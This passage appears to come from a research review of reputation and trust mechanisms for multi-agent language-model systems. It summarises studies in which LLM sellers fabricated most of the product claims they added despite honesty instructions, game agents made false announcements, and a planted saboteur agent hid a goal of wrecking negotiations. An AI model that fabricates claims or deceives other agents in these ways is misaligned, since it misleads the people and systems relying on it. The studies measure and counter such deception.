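| MiniRep | 66.75 | 61.95 | 77.75 | 78.15 |

Even the Beta system, which uses simple counts, prevented most of the damage from the attacks, though it made results slightly worse when nobody attacked. MiniRep did clearly better than the others in maths, but only very slightly better in programming under attack. On the emotion task under attack, it came first by one measure and third by another, behind the Beta system and a simple running score of each agent's past quality.

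Part of MiniRep's advantage probably comes from checking answers rather than remembering who gave them. MiniRep used the small model's verdict before choosing an answer, while the other reputation systems used it only afterwards, to update their records. EigenTrust was also at a disadvantage because the agents did not rate one another. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to give every agent the same opinions, which removed the differences between raters that EigenTrust was designed to use.

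MiniRep did fairly well against agents that earned trust before attacking. In eight such tests on programming tasks, it beat the best rival five times, tied twice and lost once. The margins were at most three tasks in 100, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim they are statistically significant.

These experiments tested how to count votes. In the main ones, the agents did not discuss their answers, so no model could believe or doubt another. Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, found that language models in a debate can be driven to conform to a wrong majority.

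### Penalties when nobody can check the truth

A reputation score can also discourage a sender from lying. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this in a simulated market where language models wrote product listings. They counted a claim that a seller added as fabricated if the product's record did not support it. Under competitive pressure, sellers fabricated between 63% and 80% of the claims they added, despite instructions to be honest.

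The platform in this market cannot check the products. It sees only complaints, some of which come by mistake from buyers who were not misled. Let D be the rate of complaints against a seller and r the seller's reputation, between 0 and 1. In each round, the platform reduces the seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The platform forgives complaints below the threshold τ, so that honest sellers are not penalised for mistaken ones. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for sellers with good reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

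With τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, the penalty for a complaint rate of 0.175 is 0.10c for a seller whose reputation is close to zero and 0.46c for one whose reputation is perfect. The threshold worked as intended, and honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the Beta reputation system and 91% under a flat penalty.

Yang and colleagues tested four models as sellers: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The penalty alone barely changed how much they fabricated. They fabricated less only when a seller whose rating had just fallen also received a short note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. The note did not mention honesty. When the sellers kept this advice in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in Gemma and Llama, the two that fabricated most, and by 17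 and 34 points in the other two.

A neutral note sent at the same moments had almost no effect, so the sellers were not just reacting to extra text. When they were told in every round that fabrication damages reputation and sales, the fabrication rate was still close to one half. The condition for when a lie benefits its sender assumes that the sender weighs the immediate gain against the later loss of trust. These models had a reason to be honest as soon as the penalty existed, but they generally acted on it only after being prompted to think about why their sales had dropped.

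When language models acting as buyers had to choose between an honest listing and one with a single invented feature, Gemma chose the false listing 80% of the time, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini at least 95%, and Llama almost always. The market therefore could not rely on buyers to spot lies from the text. This does not prove that the models were unusually gullible, because a product with more features is better if the listing is true. In the main simulation, Yang and colleagues made demand depend on reputation, so sellers with poor ratings lost customers. The experiment shows what this penalty can do if buyers respond to ratings, but not whether they would.

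### Showing models a record of past lies

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues took a step towards letting models judge senders' reliability for themselves. The paper describes a game for 20 agents, all run by gpt-5-mini. The agents build up industry and armies, attack their neighbours, and share an environment whose collapse ends the game for everyone. In some versions, each agent announces whether it will attack on the next turn, and whom. In some of those versions, each agent also sees a summary of how often each neighbour's past announcements matched its actions.

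Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. They found that 44% of announcements were false when the instructions did not mention lying, and 65% were false when the instructions explicitly allowed it. Most false announcements threatened an attack that never came or named the wrong target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

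The record of past truthfulness left the overall rate of lying largely unchanged, but it made broken promises of peace even rarer. Groups also did better when agents could see the record. The share of the environment that survived rose from 40% to 54% without permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% with it. The number of attacks hardly changed.

The study counts any mismatch between an announcement and the next action as a lie, but an agent may have meant what it announced and then changed its mind when it saw its neighbours' new strength, which would not be deception as defined here. The measurements also cover only what agents announced and did, so they do not show whether agents gave less weight to announcements from neighbours with bad records. The environment may have lasted longer because agents discounted liars, because they behaved more carefully when others could see their records,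 or for some other reason.

### Trust that models form themselves

Other experiments leave the judgement to the models. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents form reputations from their own encounters and from gossip, and use them to decide how to behave and whom to deal with. In three scenarios, ranging from classic social dilemmas to more realistic ones, agents using RepuNet chose reputable partners and avoided a collapse of cooperation.

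That is good evidence that reputation can affect how language models treat one another, but weaker evidence that they can resist deception, because agents can cooperate while believing false things about one another. Bhandary and colleagues cite work by Curvo (2025) on how models' skill at deceiving grows and spreads faster than their skill at detecting deception.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested detection more directly in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five agents negotiate over a project with five issues and four options for each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. A deal passes if four of the five agents accept it, and a game ends without agreement after 15 failed proposals. One agent has a secret goal of making every negotiation fail, but it has to give plausible reasons for its votes. Every game has at least seven deals that would suit all four honest agents, who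 could pass any of them without the saboteur's vote.

Sarker and colleagues had the same five agents play 20 games in a row. Between games, each agent kept only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, not the transcripts. The researchers compared three ways for an agent to update these scores: by reporting good and bad behaviour to a Beta reputation system, by applying fixed criteria, or by choosing its own criteria. They concentrated on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast because the other models they tried either reached agreement almost every time or often accepted deals worse for them than no deal.

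The agents were good at identifying the saboteur. By the fifth game in the main experiment, between 82.5% and 100% of honest agents' assessments ranked it below every honest agent. Over the whole series, Gemini did best with its own criteria and Grok with the fixed ones. The Beta system came second for both and was the only method whose detection rate stayed above 89% throughout. Under that system, the saboteur's score stayed near its starting value of 0.5 while the honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, because agents reported much more good behaviour than bad.

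The agents also discounted the saboteur's proposals, accepting 15% to 28% of them, compared with 48% to 60% of those from honest agents. But this did not reliably help them reach agreement. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal when agents used their own criteria. Two of the honest agents in the main experiment were hard bargainers, who hold out for more than the minimum they need, while the other experiment had only one.

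| What agents had | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| Their own scores | 47.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Their own scores and advice on using them | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| Random scores and the same advice | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 55.5 |

Scores alone produced no statistically significant increase. Advice on how to use the scores when proposing and voting helped Grok in both experiments, and seems to have helped Gemini only in the second. The tests with random scores show that the advice had its full effect only when the scores were accurate.

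Grok's original scores were good enough. Sarker and colleagues replayed the games with advice, using the scores that Grok had formed without it. In the experiment with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had updated the scores. In the main experiment, the increases were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Gemini's trust scores were more accurate but helped it less, because its hard bargainers mostly disregarded them when casting a deciding vote. In about 90% of its failed games in the main experiment, an honest agent had proposed a deal that was good enough for all four honest agents, but a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected it. The hard bargainer usually distrusted the right agent, so it could have inferred that the saboteur would vote no regardless and that its own vote would decide the outcome. Across both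 models, the hard bargainers made this inference in only 0.8% of such cases.
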